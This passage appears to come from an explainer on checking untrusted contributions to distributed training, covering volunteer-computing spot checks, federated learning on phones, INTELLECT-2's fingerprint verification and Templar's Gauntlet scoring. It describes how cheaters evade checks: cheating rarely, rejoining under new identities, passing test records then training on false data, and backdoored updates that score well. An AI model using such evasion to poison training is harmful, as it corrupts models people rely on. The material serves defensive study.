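Volunteer computing projects have faced a similar problem. They send pieces of a large calculation to strangers' home computers, some of which return false results. The project can give out some tasks whose answers it already knows, or repeat a random sample of the work itself. If it checks a share p of all tasks, a computer that cheats on c of them escapes with probability

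$$(1-p)^c$$

If a project checks a random 10% of tasks, a computer that cheats on 20 tasks has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of escaping detection. If the project catches the computer, it can also discard all of that computer's earlier results. A modest amount of checking works well against someone who cheats often, but less well against someone who cheats only once, and so escapes 90% of the time, or someone who can return under a new identity.

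Most phones in a large federated system take part only a few times. A more basic obstacle is that to check a phone's training by repeating it, the server would need the phone's records, which federated learning is meant to keep from it. The server could send the phone test records and check the result, but a malicious phone could handle those correctly and still train on false records afterwards. Protected server hardware could repeat the training on encrypted uploads, but neither this nor a proof of correct training would show whether the labels are true.

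### How open networks check strangers' work

In 2025 and 2026, several projects trained language models partly or wholly on computers that strangers connected over the internet. Their training data was not private, so the checkers could use it too, which gave these projects an important advantage over phone systems.

Prime Intellect, an American company, trained the 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025. The model learned from its own attempts at mathematics and programming problems. Strangers' computers generated these attempts but didn't update the model. According to the technical report, each computer also submitted a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate values. A checker ran the finished text through the same model and compared the values, which would differ if the computer had secretly used a smaller or altered model. Checking is much faster than generating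 the text, because a model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once. The network also assigned each computer its problems, so nobody could choose only easy ones.

Another network, Templar, let strangers send updates, which is closer to federated learning. Its 2025 technical report, *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describes a checking system called Gauntlet. Each participant is assigned text to train on. A checker measures the model's error on that text, moves the model slightly in the direction of the participant's update and measures again. It then repeats the test on other, randomly chosen text. An honest update should reduce the error most on the assigned text. If it doesn't, the participant may have copied someone else's update or skipped the work. The network pays participants according to their scores and includes the best-scoring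 updates in the average.

The 2025 report covers a model with 1.2 billion parameters. In 2026, the same approach supported the training of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, again by participants who could join without permission.

A keyboard company can't copy Gauntlet directly, because it doesn't have the text on its users' phones. If it can see individual updates, it could test each one on public text, but this would have the same weaknesses as FLTrust's clean examples. Honest updates from people who write unusually might score badly, and an update with a backdoor could score well.
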